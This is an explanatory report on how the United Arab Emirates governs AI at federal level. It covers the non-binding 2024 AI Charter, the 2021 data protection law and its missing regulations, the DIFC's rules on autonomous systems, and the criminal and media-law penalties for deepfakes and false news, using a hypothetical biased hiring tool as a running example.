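# Federal AI rules in the United Arab Emirates: the AI Charter, the data protection law, deepfake rules and AI-drafted legislation

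## How the UAE makes federal rules, and what the 2024 AI Charter says

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven emirates on the Arabian Peninsula: Abu Dhabi, Dubai, Sharjah, Ras Al Khaimah, Ajman, Umm Al Quwain and Fujairah. Each has a hereditary ruler. The federal government appointed a minister for artificial intelligence in 2017 and wants the country to be a leading AI nation by 2031, but it has passed no general law on AI. It relies instead on a short charter of principles from 2024, a data protection law from 2021, and criminal and media rules that also apply to AI-made content. These instruments differ greatly in legal weight. Since April 2025 the Cabinet has also had an office for using AI to draft and review laws.

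What any of these can do for or against a person depends, to begin with, on how a federal rule comes into being.

### From bill to law

The seven rulers sit on the Federal Supreme Council, the highest authority in the country, with one vote each. Under the Constitution (in English, Constitute Project's *United Arab Emirates 1971 (rev. 2009)*), a substantive decision needs five votes, including those of Abu Dhabi and Dubai, so either of the two can block such a decision. The rulers elect the President from among themselves. The Cabinet runs the federal government, prepares bills and issues executive regulations, which are the detailed rules that put a law into effect. It may not use those regulations to amend a law, suspend it or exempt anyone from it.

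The Federal National Council (FNC) is the federation's closest equivalent to a parliament. It has forty members: eight each from Abu Dhabi and Dubai, six each from Sharjah and Ras Al Khaimah, and four from each of the other three emirates. Each emirate decides how to choose its members, and in practice an electorate picks half and the rulers appoint the rest.

An ordinary bill starts in the Cabinet, which sends it to the FNC. The FNC debates it and may approve, amend or reject it. The Cabinet then submits the bill to the President, who forwards it to the Supreme Council. Once the rulers have sanctioned it, the President signs and promulgates it. The FNC can delay and persuade, but under Article 110 of the Constitution it cannot stop a bill from becoming law. If it rejects a bill, or amends it in a way the President or the rulers dislike, they may send it back. If the FNC does not change its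 position, the President may promulgate the bill anyway with the rulers' sanction.

A federal decree-law bypasses the FNC. When the Supreme Council is in recess and legislation is urgently needed, Article 113 allows the President and the Cabinet to issue a decree-law at once, provided it does not conflict with the Constitution. They must submit it to the Supreme Council within a week. If the Council approves it, the decree-law has full force and the FNC is notified at its next meeting. If the Council rejects it, the decree-law lapses, though the Council may let its past effects stand. Article 113 does not define urgency or limit the size or permanence of the subjects a decree-law may cover.

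*AI laws and regulation in United Arab Emirates*, by the law firm CMS, lists three federal laws that bear on AI: a 2018 law on experimental projects, the 2021 data protection law and the 2021 cybercrime law. All three are decree-laws, so under the text of the constitution, the FNC's role was to be notified of them.

The Constitution also limits what federal law can cover. It reserves some subjects to the federation, including telecommunications, banking and the main criminal, civil and commercial codes, and leaves the rest to the emirates. AI is on neither of the Constitution's two lists of federal subjects, and emirates have passed their own laws on it. Latham & Watkins' *AI in the UAE* (2025) gives two examples: a 2023 Dubai law that requires autonomous vehicles to have a licence to use the roads, and a January 2024 Abu Dhabi law that set up a council to regulate AI projects and investment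 in that emirate.

The financial free zones are a larger exception. Article 121 gives the federation alone the power to regulate these zones and to decide how far they are exempt from federal legislation. The two zones are the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), and each has its own civil and commercial law, including a data protection law. Federal criminal law still applies in both, but other federal rules usually do not, according to a 2024 overview by the law firm White & Case. The overview counts about three dozen other free zones as part of the "mainland", so federal civil law does apply to companies there.

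### Who is in charge of AI

Omar Al Olama has been the minister for AI since the post began in 2017. His title is now Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications. His department, usually called the AI Office, has mostly produced guidance, such as an ethics guide in December 2022 and the Charter in 2024.

On 14 June 2026 the Prime Minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a successor to it, the Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data (the AI and Data Authority). The Authority takes over the responsibilities of the AI Office, the digital government arm of the telecommunications regulator, and the Emirates Data Office, whose job is to enforce the data protection law (Ata, 2026, *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda*). Al Olama heads the Authority, which reports to the Cabinet.

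Reports differ on the Authority's role in lawmaking. Ata lists "developing legislation" as one of its tasks. The Arabic list of powers in Al Bayan's *محمد بن راشد يعتمد إنشاء الهيئة الاتحادية للذكاء الاصطناعي والبيانات* (2026), a report in a Dubai daily on the same announcement, instead includes "proposing" policies and legislation. The Arabic version fits the Constitution better, because the Cabinet initiates federal bills and the Authority answers to the Cabinet. The Authority will also write standards for AI and data management and ensure that federal bodies comply with them. The announcement does not give it similar power over private companies.

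No founding decree for the Authority appears to have been public by early December 2026. It is therefore unclear whether the Authority will be able to investigate companies, fine them or hear complaints. A new Ministerial Council for AI and Development also joined the federal structure in 2026, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات.. تشريعات وقرارات استباقية ترسخ نموذجاً متقدماً لإدارة التحولات* (2026), a report from the state news agency.

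These bodies have no AI statute to administer. CMS reports that no dedicated AI law is in force and, under the heading of forthcoming legislation, answers "Not at present". No draft seems to have surfaced since. On 1 October 2026, the columnist Nidal Al Tunaiji, in Al Bayan's *الإمارات تكتب قانون المستقبل* (2026) ("The Emirates writes the law of the future"), was still asking who is responsible when an AI system makes a mistake and who reviews its decisions, and urged legislators to answer.

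Even without an AI statute, general laws on contracts, crime and data apply to AI. White & Case warned, however, that legislators wrote many of these laws for other purposes and that they may not be fit for AI. Under a 2018 decree-law on experimental projects, the Cabinet may also grant an interim licence, or a temporary exemption from federal law, to a project that no existing regulation covers while officials draft suitable rules.

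### The twelve principles

The Cabinet approved the Charter in June 2024, and the AI Office unveiled it afterwards at a summer camp where students learn about AI, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches AI Charter*. DataGuidance's *UAE* reports that the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs announced the launch on 30 July. CMS and Latham & Watkins date the Charter to June, while the cover of the UAE government's *The UAE Charter for the Development & Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is dated July.

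The Charter is about four pages long. Its introduction describes it as "a guiding framework to protect the rights of the UAE community". Twelve numbered principles follow, most of them a sentence or two long. They fall into four groups.

Four principles concern the qualities of AI systems. The government wants all systems to meet "the highest safety standards" and "encourages modifying or removing systems that pose risks." It also hopes to tackle "the challenges posed by AI algorithms" in relation to bias, so that the technology is open to everyone without discrimination. The privacy principle makes the privacy of community members a top priority, and the same sentence mentions support for innovation and the need for data. The transparency principle aims at a clear understanding of how AI systems work and reach decisions.

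Three more principles deal with control and responsibility. The human oversight principle stresses "the irreplaceable value of human judgment" in correcting errors and biases. In the accountability principle, the UAE takes a "responsible and proactive stance" and stresses the importance of governance and accountability, but doesn't specify who should account to whom. The last of the twelve principles stresses compliance with international treaties and local laws.

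Another three describe what AI is for: stronger ties between humans and machines, commitment to human values and fundamental rights, and "peaceful coexistence" with AI without compromising human security. The remaining two are national ambitions. One is technological excellence aimed at global leadership, and the other is public awareness of AI and fair access to its benefits.

Most of these sentences have the UAE as their subject, and their verbs are "aims", "seeks", "encourages" and "emphasizes". None has a developer, an employer or a ministry as its subject, and the words "shall" and "must" do not occur, so the Charter states only what the government hopes for.

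Latham & Watkins describes the Charter as non-binding. It contains no definitions, so a reader cannot tell which software counts as AI or how much unequal treatment amounts to bias. In 2024 White & Case could find no single definition of AI in mainland rules, only one in a 2023 guideline for government services. The Charter does not require anyone to test a system, keep records or tell people about the system. It names no regulator, sets no penalty and offers no way to complain. Its twelfth principle refers to laws that were already binding and would remain so if the government withdrew the Charter.

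The UAE government's web portal also lists the Charter as a policy, on a page dated 30 June 2026 that sets out its objectives and expected outcomes. The expected outcomes include more investment and a better position for the UAE in global indices.

### A biased hiring tool

Suppose a retailer in mainland Dubai screens job applications with software trained on its past hiring, and the software marks women down. A qualified woman is rejected within minutes of applying and suspects that the software marked her down because of her sex.

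She can cite the Charter in a letter to the retailer. The principle on bias describes her complaint. The oversight principle suggests that a person should have caught the error, and the transparency principle suggests that someone should be able to explain the decision to her. A company that cares about its standing with the government might well take the letter seriously.

If it does not, the Charter gives her nothing further. She has no right under it to learn that software scored her application, to see the reasons or to have a person review the decision. The retailer had no duty to test the tool before using it. No office takes complaints about departures from the Charter, and a court could not award damages for a breach because the Charter imposes no obligations.

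Her real claims come from other laws. The federal labour law, a decree-law of 2021, forbids discrimination in access to work on several grounds, including sex, whether a manager or a program screens the applicants. Latham & Watkins suggest that liability for negligence under the 1985 civil code could extend to carelessly designed or supervised AI systems. A new civil code has since replaced that one, and Al Bayan reports that it gives judges more freedom to choose a just solution where no legislative text covers the case. A judge might then conceivably use the Charter to help decide what a careful company does, although no reported case of this kind has come to light. The Constitution helps her less, because although Article 25 makes all persons equal in law, its ban on distinctions of race, nationality, faith or social status protects only citizens.

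Under any of these laws, she would struggle to prove her case because she does not know what the software did. If the retailer had its offices in the DIFC, the free zone's data protection rules would require it to give users clear notice that an AI system was in use and to describe the system's purposes and principles. White & Case describe these duties as binding and overseen by a data protection commissioner. An applicant who counted as a user of the system would at least have that information to start from. The Charter calls for the same kind of openness across the whole country, but it is not binding.

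The Charter contains no test and requires none, although *Adopted AI Office Charter for Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, from the tracking service Digital Policy Alert, classes it as a "testing requirement". The Charter also created no new liabilities for AI companies. After July 2024, they could be sued or prosecuted only on grounds that already existed under other laws.

### Is a charter enough?

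Al Olama argued for light regulation in an October 2026 interview with CNBC, which Al Bayan's *عمر العلماء* (2026) reported. The minister said that the UAE would not slow AI down, that obstructing innovation was entirely the wrong way to handle the technology, and that the country's rules were proactive without being restrictive. A charter suits that outlook because the Cabinet can approve one in a month, revise it when the technology changes, and show it to investors as a sign that the country takes ethics seriously and does not intend to burden them.

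Ashraf Keshk of Derasat, a Bahraini research centre, also saw merit in the charter. In *A new charter for artificial intelligence in the United Arab Emirates*, Keshk argued that its principles aim to balance the benefits of AI with the security of society, and that national charters could help states move towards an international consensus. But Keshk also pointed to the European Union's binding AI Act and suggested that the Gulf states might need a unified law of their own.

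Zil Rehman, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, noted in the firm's *UAE launches AI charter with focus on human wellbeing* that the Charter does not set out any enforcement mechanism or penalties. Rehman still advised businesses to "give effect to" it, which is sensible because the government is a major customer and licensor. Rehman also expected further developments "in the foreseeable future", but more than two years later, no penalties have followed. Al Tunaiji was more specific in an earlier column, Al Bayan's *الذكاء الاصطناعي ومستقبل التشريع* (2026), calling for clear rules on the responsibilities of those who develop, use and operate AI, and a guarantee that decisions affecting individuals can be reviewed.

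The two sides' positions overlap. Al Olama complained in the same interview that technology companies call themselves "labs", as if they were non-profit bodies with no responsibilities, and said the debate should be about holding them to account. Al Tunaiji praised the flexibility of the UAE's approach and wanted any new law to be flexible too. They disagree over whether existing rules are enough to hold anyone to account.

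The critics seem to be right on that point. Flexibility is a good reason to keep technical detail out of a statute, since a list of required tests from 2024 would look old by now. It is a much weaker reason to leave open who is responsible for the harm when a hiring tool discriminates, because a legislator can settle that without predicting the next model. Speed is also a weaker reason to use a charter in the UAE than it would be elsewhere, because the government can issue a decree-law without waiting for the FNC. The Dubai law on autonomous vehicles, which covers licences, inspections and operators' liability, shows that authorities in the country write binding rules for AI when they want them.

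The Charter could still matter if regulators cited it or public buyers wrote it into their contracts, but evidence of either is hard to find. White & Case had seen no enforcement action against AI operators on the mainland as of 2024. A year later, Latham & Watkins wrote that a non-binding government guide on generative AI in the media had influenced regulators and public procurement, but it did not say the same of the Charter. The Charter's principles are perhaps most likely to gain some force, at least within government, through the new Authority's power to set standards for federal bodies.

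In August 2026 an FNC committee reported that the country had no clear national framework for using AI tools in official statistics, according to Amr Bayoumi's article *لحماية البيانات* (2026) in the newspaper Emarat Al Youm. The committee wanted strict controls on what data such tools may receive and how they process it, and wanted these in place before any agency adopted the tools. The federal statistics centre replied that it did not use generative AI in its statistical work and that regulating such tools was outside its remit.

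## The 2021 personal data law and its missing regulations

The personal data protection law (PDPL), Federal Decree-Law 45 of 2021, is the federal law that comes closest to regulating AI. Software that scores, ranks or recognises people needs data about them, and the PDPL, unlike the Charter, puts legal duties on whoever handles that data. It also lets people object to some automated decisions and ask for a human review. The President issued the law on 20 September 2021, and it took effect on 2 January 2022. According to *Data protection laws*, a page on the UAE government's web portal, it was the first federal law that officials drafted with major technology companies. Almost five years on, the Cabinet appears not to have issued the law's executive regulations or set its penalties, and there is no sign that anyone has enforced it.

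### Who has to comply

The UAE government's *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (2021), in its official English translation, places most duties on the "controller", the company or person that decides why and how to process personal data. It places others on the "processor", which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A retailer that uses another company's software to screen job applicants is a controller, and the software company is usually a processor if it runs the tool for the retailer.

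Personal data means any data about an identifiable person, including a voice or an image. Processing covers almost any electronic operation on it, from collection to erasure. The Arabic text, which is the authentic version, ends the list of operations with a phrase that can mean creating either "forms" or "models" of the data. Collecting and using personal data to train a model is processing under either reading, though that one word would be a weak basis for a rule about AI training.

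Article 2 applies the law to controllers and processors in the UAE, wherever the people whose data they handle live, and to those abroad that process the data of people in the UAE. On paper, a foreign chatbot company with users in Sharjah owes them the same duties as a local one.

Article 2 excludes from the PDPL government data, government bodies that control or process personal data, and personal data held by the security and judicial authorities. It also excludes health data and banking and credit data where other legislation protects them. Companies in free zones with their own data protection legislation, such as the DIFC and ADGM, are exempt too, but the law still applies to companies in free zones without such legislation. The PDPL therefore does not cover a police force's face recognition or a ministry's benefits software, and it covers little of a bank's credit scoring.

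The law seems to cover state-owned companies, because its definition of an "establishment" includes companies that the federal government or an emirate owns in whole or in part. But the law does not define a government body, so a state company with public functions might still argue that it is one.

### Consent without "legitimate interests"

Article 4 prohibits processing personal data without the person's consent and then lists ten exceptions. A controller may go ahead without consent if the processing is necessary for:

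- the public interest, public health, or medical care and occupational medicine
- legal claims, or judicial or security procedures
- archives, or scientific, historical and statistical studies
- the interests of the person concerned
- obligations and rights under employment or social security law
- a contract with the person, or steps the person requests towards one
- the controller's obligations under other laws

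The tenth exception is for data that people have themselves made public. An eleventh item allows the executive regulations to add more.

European law has a further ground, "legitimate interests", which lets a company process data for a sound business reason unless the person's rights outweigh it. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, lists this ground for the federal law as well as for the DIFC and ADGM. Article 4 of the federal law does not contain it in either language. The nearest wording is in Article 15, which lets people demand erasure when the controller has no "legitimate reasons" to continue, but that limits keeping data and does not permit collecting it. Chambers' list seems to blend the three regimes. The Cabinet could add the ground by regulation, but until it does, mainland companies cannot rely on it.

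A shop that wants to train an AI model on its customers' purchases cannot rely on its commercial interest alone. The contract exception covers what the shop needs to do to serve the customer, which rarely includes training a general model. The exception for public data helps companies that scrape the web, but it covers only what people published about themselves, so it would not cover a photograph that a friend posted.

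Consent must be specific and unambiguous, and the controller must be able to prove it. People can withdraw consent at any time and then ask for their data to be erased, but withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. The law does not address what should happen to a model already trained on the data. It also sets no minimum age for giving consent. Eduverse's *UAE — Personal Data Protection Law (Federal Decree-Law 45/2021)*, a reference page for education technology companies, reports that a search of the Arabic text found no provision on minors.

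### Decisions made by software

The law defines profiling as automated processing that assesses aspects of a person, for example by analysing or predicting their finances, health, preferences, behaviour, movements or reliability. Most recruitment, credit and recommendation systems fit that description. Automated processing includes systems that run with "limited human supervision and intervention", so the rules still apply if a clerk merely approves the system's output. In this respect the PDPL is broader than the European Union's equivalent right, which concerns decisions based solely on automated processing.

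Article 18 gives people a right to object to automated decisions, but its English and Arabic versions differ. The English covers "any decisions resulting from automated processing", particularly those that have a legal impact or affect the person adversely. The Arabic covers only decisions with legal consequences or a serious effect on the person. The government's legislation portal gives precedence to the Arabic, as Eduverse notes, so the narrower right applies. It should cover a refused job or tenancy but would not cover a list of suggested films.

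People cannot object to automated processing if their contract with the controller provides for it, if another law requires it, or if they consented to it beforehand. The consent exception could greatly weaken the right to object, because a company can ask for consent on the same form that starts the process.

Article 18 also requires the controller, without exception, to involve a human in reviewing an automated decision when the person asks. Someone who consented can therefore no longer object but can still insist on a review. Chambers overstates the federal right when it describes it as a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, because the company may let the software decide first and leave the individual to object or request a review. The article does not specify what an objection achieves, how quickly the review must happen or whether the reviewer must give reasons.

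People also have to ask whether software made the decision. Article 13 requires the controller to tell them, before processing starts, why it will process their data, who will receive it and how it will protect data sent abroad, but not whether decisions will be automated. Asking is free, but the controller may refuse to answer if doing so could harm its information security or other people's privacy.

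Under Article 21, a controller must assess the impact of its processing in advance if it will process large volumes of sensitive data, such as health or biometric data, or use automated processing to evaluate people systematically and comprehensively, with legal or serious effects on them. The assessment must describe the processing, weigh whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and safeguards. The article does not require the controller to publish the assessment or send it to the regulator.

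Article 9 requires a controller to notify the Data Office of a data breach, and to notify the people affected if the breach would harm their privacy. Chambers reports that the controller must do this immediately, while Eduverse finds no deadline. Both are partly right, because the duty arises as soon as the controller learns of the breach, but the article leaves the deadline to the executive regulations.

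The rules on transfers abroad affect any company that sends customer data to an AI model on foreign servers. Article 22 allows transfers to countries with suitable data protection laws, in cases that the Data Office has approved. Article 23 allows transfers on other grounds, including when the person explicitly consents, when the transfer is necessary for a contract with that person, or when a contract binds a recipient in a country with no data protection law. Read literally, neither Article 22 nor the provision on binding contracts covers a country that has a strict data protection law but lacks the Data Office's approval, so a company sending data there would need consent or another of the narrower grounds.

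### The regulations that never came

Article 28 gave the Cabinet six months from the law's issuance to produce the executive regulations, so they were due around 20 March 2022. They are to specify the deadline for breach notices, which small processors the Data Office may exempt, when a company needs a data protection officer, and the conditions for transfers under Article 23.

Companies' deadline for compliance also depends on the regulations. Article 29 gives controllers and processors six months from the date of the regulations to comply, and the Cabinet may extend this by another six. Because there are no regulations, that period has not begun.

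The PDPL also contains no fines. Under Article 26, the Cabinet must issue a decision that lists the violations and the penalty for each. Both this decision and the regulations require a proposal from the director general of the Data Office, so both are delayed while the Office is not working.

Several sources indicate that the PDPL's executive regulations are still missing. In October 2025, a Ministry of Justice compilation of technology laws included the credit information law with its executive regulations, but listed none for the PDPL. *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (June 2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reported that the Cabinet had still not issued the PDPL's regulations. Eduverse searched the official legislation portal in Arabic on 20 September 2026 and found none, and no sign of them had appeared by early December.

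Lawyers describe the law's present status differently. The Global Legal Post's *UAE overview* treats its implementation as waiting for the end of the six-month period, whereas Eduverse regards the duties in Articles 5 to 23 as already in force. The law's text supports Eduverse's reading, because Article 31 brings the whole law into force on 2 January 2022 and Article 29 only gives companies time to adjust. The difference is small in practice, because a company accused of a breach today can answer that its time to comply has not started, and no authority can fine it.

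The PDPL has some influence through Abu Dhabi's education regulator, which requires private schools to vet suppliers of educational technology and tell those suppliers that the law binds them, according to Eduverse. Customers also have some protection under the 2020 consumer protection law, which stops suppliers from using their data for marketing. The Cabinet issued executive regulations for that law in 2023, according to Hadef & Partners' *Understanding and complying with the UAE federal data protection law*, so the PDPL's delay does not reflect how the Cabinet treats every law of this kind.

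### From the Data Office to the AI and Data Authority

The President created the regulator on the same day as the PDPL. The UAE government's *Federal Decree by Law of 2021 Establishing of the Emirates Data Office* (2021) attached it to the Cabinet but gave it legal personality and financial and administrative independence. The office was to investigate compliance, handle complaints, issue guidance and propose legislation. The telecommunications regulator was to provide administrative support for the office's first two years.

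Little of this seems to have happened. DataGuidance's *United Arab Emirates Federal* described the Data Office as not yet operational, and Morgan Lewis wrote in June 2026 that it had never become fully operational. All the penalties listed in Chambers' 2026 guide come from the ADGM. Even a working Data Office would have had limited powers to investigate. Controllers must show it their processing records on request, but under Article 7 they have to supply other information only after a decision by a judicial authority.

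The new AI and Data Authority, which takes over the Data Office's responsibilities, may end the delay. The law firm Morgan Lewis says people in the market generally expect the Authority to finish the regulations and start enforcing the law, and it thinks the structural conditions for progress are in place for the first time. The firm also sees a risk that AI policy and digital government will crowd out data protection at first.

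The Authority also has a conflict of interest. According to Ata, it is to increase the AI sector's contribution to the economy and coordinate the adoption of AI agents in government. The same body, under the minister for AI, would have to forbid an AI company, perhaps one the minister had courted, from training on its customers' data.

The objection seems sound to me as a matter of design, although the Data Office was also close to the government, since it belonged to the Cabinet and depended on it for the penalties. A regulator with mixed motives might also do more for people than one that never opened. The founding decree could partly address the objection by giving data complaints to a separate unit that publishes its decisions. Appeals also need attention, because Article 25 requires people to complain to the Data Office's own director general before they can challenge its decisions elsewhere.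 Simply transferring the Office's powers would keep that step inside the Authority.

### What the DIFC does differently

The DIFC's data protection law, which a commissioner enforces, dates from 2020. In 2023 the zone added Regulation 10, which covers AI and other systems that process personal data autonomously or semi-autonomously. The DIFC proposed the rules that April and consulted on them for 30 days, according to Gokulan's *Dubai’s DIFC tightens data protection for AI networks*. They were in force by September, and full enforcement began on 1 January 2026, as Noqta's *DIFC Regulation 10 AI compliance Dubai 2026* (2026) reports.

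Regulation 10 begins by defining who is responsible for a system, so a company cannot shift responsibility to the software. The DIFC treats the "deployer", whoever authorises the system or benefits from it, as the controller. The "operator", the provider that runs the system on the deployer's instructions, counts as the processor.

Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026) sets out the following duties. People must receive the notice about AI systems when they first use the service. It must describe the system's purposes, its output, how the company uses that output and the limits people have set on the system. Deployers and operators must keep a register of the systems' uses that records whether they make automated decisions, and must be able to explain the processing in non-technical terms. They also need evidence that the system calls in a human when its processing may produce unfair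 or discriminatory results.

High-risk processing is subject to stricter conditions: the system is certified under requirements set by the commissioner, humans have defined or approved its purposes, and an "autonomous systems officer" is appointed to oversee it. Mayer Brown presents these as alternatives, while Noqta says both the officer and certification are compulsory. As of January 2026, the commissioner had not published the certification requirements. If all the conditions apply together, companies could not lawfully run high-risk systems until those requirements existed.

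The DIFC consulted on amendments to its data protection regulations from 18 June to 18 July 2026. Dayanand (2026), in *DIFC gives firms 30 days to respond to new AI data rules*, quotes the DIFC's chief legal officer, Jacques Visser, on the need for a framework that is "practical, clear and able to respond" to how people use the technology. According to Hadef & Partners' *AI and data privacy proposed changes to the DIFC data protection regulations* (2026), the draft adds safety, including protection from physical harm, to the principles for designing systems. Autonomous systems officers would need more technical and regulatory expertise than ordinary data protection officers, and companies without one would still have to make somebody responsible. A new Regulation 11 would let the commissioner recognise outside certification schemes, which could spare companies a second round of tests. Hadef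 & Partners considers these changes refinements rather than a restructuring. The DIFC does not appear to have adopted the amendments by early December.

The federal government could borrow from this experience, as Morgan Lewis suggests, since the PDPL draws on many of the same principles. More mainland residents may also come under the free zones' rules. *UAE eases rules for financial free zones to do business on mainland* (Jain, 2026) reports that a federal decree-law of November 2026 allows firms in the financial centres to serve mainland customers. The PDPL's exclusion depends on where the company is, not where the customer lives. Unless the new decree-law provides otherwise, a Dubai resident may have stronger data rights against a DIFC firm than against a mainland one.

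### One applicant, three refusals

Suppose the woman whose application the retailer's software rejected also applies to an investment firm in the DIFC and to a federal ministry, and both use the same screening tool and turn her down.

She can use the PDPL against the mainland retailer. She can ask whether the decision was automated, object to it, and request a human review. If she agreed on the application form to automated screening, she loses the right to object but keeps the right to a review. The retailer should also have assessed the tool's impact before using it. These rights and duties give her letter more force than citing the Charter would. If the retailer ignores her, she can complain to the Data Office under Article 24, but it has no penalties to impose. The PDPL has no article on compensation either, so a claim for damages would have to rest on other laws. The retailer would probably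 also argue that its compliance period had not begun.

At the DIFC firm, she should have received a notice about the system when she opened the online application. She can ask for a plain explanation of the outcome and challenge it by complaining to the commissioner, who can investigate, order the firm to change its practice and fine it if it does not comply. Chambers reports fines of $10,000 to $100,000. She can also apply to the DIFC's court for compensation if the breach caused her damage. Neither Chambers nor Mayer Brown cites a decided case under Regulation 10. The commissioner in the ADGM, which has a separate system, has enforced data rights, fining Okadoc Technologies $20,000 in May 2024 for failing to answer one person's request for their data.

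She has no claim against the ministry under either law. The PDPL excludes government bodies, and the DIFC's rules do not apply to a federal ministry on the mainland. She would depend on the ministry's own appeal procedure, or on any standard for hiring software that the AI and Data Authority might later impose on federal bodies. She might have a claim against the private company that supplies the tool, since it is not a government body, but the PDPL also excludes "government data" without defining it. If applications to a ministry count as government data, the PDPL does not cover the supplier's handling of them either.

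## Deepfakes, false news and media content

Criminal and media law carry far more force in the UAE than the PDPL, because prosecutors and a working media regulator enforce them and the penalties include years in prison. Neither the cybercrime law of 2021 nor the media law of 2023 mentions AI. But both apply to deepfakes (images, videos or recordings made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not), because the laws mostly punish what people publish, whatever tools they used.

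### What the cybercrime law punishes

The UAE government's cybercrime law, titled in English *Federal Decree-Law No. (34) of 2021 On Countering Rumors and Cybercrimes* (2021), has the same date as the PDPL. According to HAS Law Firm, a 2024 amendment concerned Article 21, which covers terrorist groups.

The last paragraph of Article 44 comes closest to a ban on deepfakes. It covers anyone who uses a computer system to "modify or process any record, photo or scene" in order to defame or insult another person. The penalty is at least one year in prison, a fine of AED 250,000 to 500,000 (about $68,000 to $136,000), or both. The wording easily covers putting a real woman's face on a naked body, but it applies less clearly to a picture that software generates from a text prompt, because there may be no original photo to alter.

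Article 43 applies to anyone who insults a person online or attributes something to them that would expose them to punishment or contempt, whether or not the content was altered from an original. The fine is the same as in Article 44. The court may also impose a prison term, either with the fine or instead of it, but the article does not set its length. Insulting a public official over their work is an aggravating circumstance. Under either article, the accused can invoke a settlement with the victim at any point before the judgment is final.

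Article 6 may cover deepfakes that insult nobody, since it punishes anyone who modifies or shares another person's electronic data without permission. The penalty is at least six months in prison, a fine of AED 20,000 to 100,000, or both. Read literally, the article covers even a friendly face swap. Article 13 also makes it a crime to process residents' personal data in breach of the legislation in force. In theory, a prosecutor could use it to punish breaches of the PDPL, since the Cabinet never set that law's own penalties, but no such case is known.

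Article 52 makes it an offence to publish or reshare false news, or rumours or reports that are "tendentious", "misleading" or "contrary to what has been announced officially". The minimum penalty is one year in prison and a fine of AED 100,000. Both minimums double if the post provokes public opinion against the authorities or is made during an epidemic, crisis, emergency or disaster. The article contains no explicit requirement that the person know the news is false.

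Under Article 54, anyone who creates or modifies an "e-robot" to spread false data in the UAE faces up to two years in prison, a fine of AED 100,000 to 1 million, or both. The law defines an e-robot as a program for running automated tasks efficiently and quickly, which is broad enough to cover an AI agent that runs social media accounts. A company that makes a general-purpose model would not normally be liable, because the article requires intent to spread false data or to enable others to do so. Someone who builds a bot network may get a lighter sentence than someone who forwards a single false video, because Article 54 sets a maximum of two years, while Article 52 sets a minimum of one year.

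Sexual images of children are illegal even if they depict no real event, because the law's definition includes "fictional or simulated" scenes. Possessing one carries at least six months in prison and a fine of AED 150,000 to 1 million. Prosecutors can bring a charge over an AI-made image without using the Child Digital Safety law, Federal Decree-Law 26 of 2025, which covers the duties of platforms and internet providers towards children.

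The authorities can also order people and platforms to correct, remove or block false content. Someone who receives an order has three working days to object, and the objection fails if the authority does not answer within a week. A federal court hears any appeal in private and must decide within seven days. Objecting does not excuse leaving the content up in the meantime. The fine for ignoring an order is AED 300,000 to 1 million.

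### Media rules for anyone who posts

The UAE government's *Federal Decree by Law No. (55) of 2023 Concerning Media Regulation* covers newspapers, broadcasters, film and game companies, and individuals who provide advertising or other media content on social media, paid or unpaid. These individuals need a permit, but they are responsible for what they publish whether or not they have one. The law does not cover private correspondence. It does apply to companies in free zones, including those in zones that are exempt from the PDPL.

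Article 17 sets out fifteen content standards and allows the executive regulations to add more. Several could apply to a deepfake. Publishers must respect the system of government, its "symbols and institutions" and people's privacy, and avoid false news, misleading rumours and material "incorrectly attributed to entities or persons".

The Cabinet issued executive regulations for this law in 2024 and a schedule of fines in April 2025, so the media law has both of the things that the PDPL still lacks. The schedule, the UAE government's *Cabinet Resolution No. (42) of 2025* (2025), took effect on 29 May 2025, the date Gulf News gives for the new rules. It divides each breach of the content standards into four degrees of severity. The fines that matter most for AI-made content are these:

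| Breach | Lowest degree (AED) | Highest degree (AED) |
|---|---|---|
| Disrespecting the system of government, its symbols or institutions | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Disrespecting the state's domestic or foreign policies | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Disregarding privacy | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Publishing false news, forged documents or falsely attributed material | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Spreading rumours or misleading information | 10,000 | 80,000 |

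The fine for a fake that shows disrespect to the government can therefore be five times the fine for one that falsely attributes words to a private person. The resolution does not define the four degrees. A committee of three to seven media specialists chooses between them, considering the media, economic, political and social impact of the content. The fine doubles for a repeat violation within a year. The regulator may also close a business for up to six months or cancel a permit. Anyone it penalises has fifteen days to object to the regulator, and the objection counts as refused if the regulator does not respond within another fifteen days.

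An influencer who posts without a permit receives a written warning first, then a fine of AED 20,000, then one of AED 50,000.

Breaching the content standards can also be a crime. Under Article 19 of the cybercrime law, anyone running a website or account that publishes content that breaches them faces up to a year in prison, a fine of AED 30,000 to 300,000, or both. Someone who posts a misleading AI video could therefore face prosecution as well as an administrative fine.

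### Official approval for AI images

On 25 September 2025 the UAE Media Council, then the regulator, said in a statement that using AI or similar new technology to "depict national symbols or public figures without prior official approval" is "a clear legal violation of media content standards" (Aletihad, *UAE Media Council warns against misuse of AI in harmful content*, 2025). It added that using AI to spread misinformation, incite hatred, defame people or attack society's values is a media offence, subject to fines and administrative penalties.

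The second part of the statement restates the content standards, but the first part goes further. Article 17 requires respect for the state's symbols and bans false attribution, but it does not require approval for a picture of a public figure, and the schedule of fines lists no such breach. Unless the 2024 executive regulations contain the rule, the Council seems to have interpreted the duty to show respect as a duty to ask permission. Read literally, the statement forbids even a flattering AI portrait of a minister if it is made without permission, and it does not define "public figure".

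The National Media Authority replaced the Council on 1 January 2026 under the UAE government's *Federal Decree by Law No. (11) of 2025* (2025), which kept the Council's existing rules in force. The Authority repeated the warning on 29 September 2026. *Using AI to create images of public figures* (Ata, 2026) reports that it based the warning on rules that require respect for the system of government, national symbols and national identity, and rules that prohibit false or misleading material. The Authority also runs the state news agency, WAM, and has a legal duty to help improve the country's image. Satirists who asked it for approval would therefore be applying to a body whose job includes protecting the reputation of the people they depict.

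In August 2026, the Authority acted against two people over an offensive livestream and suspended one advertiser's permit for three months, according to *Advertiser permit suspended for three months over offensive online content* (Ata, 2026). That case did not involve AI, and no fine for AI-made content under the media law appears to have been made public.

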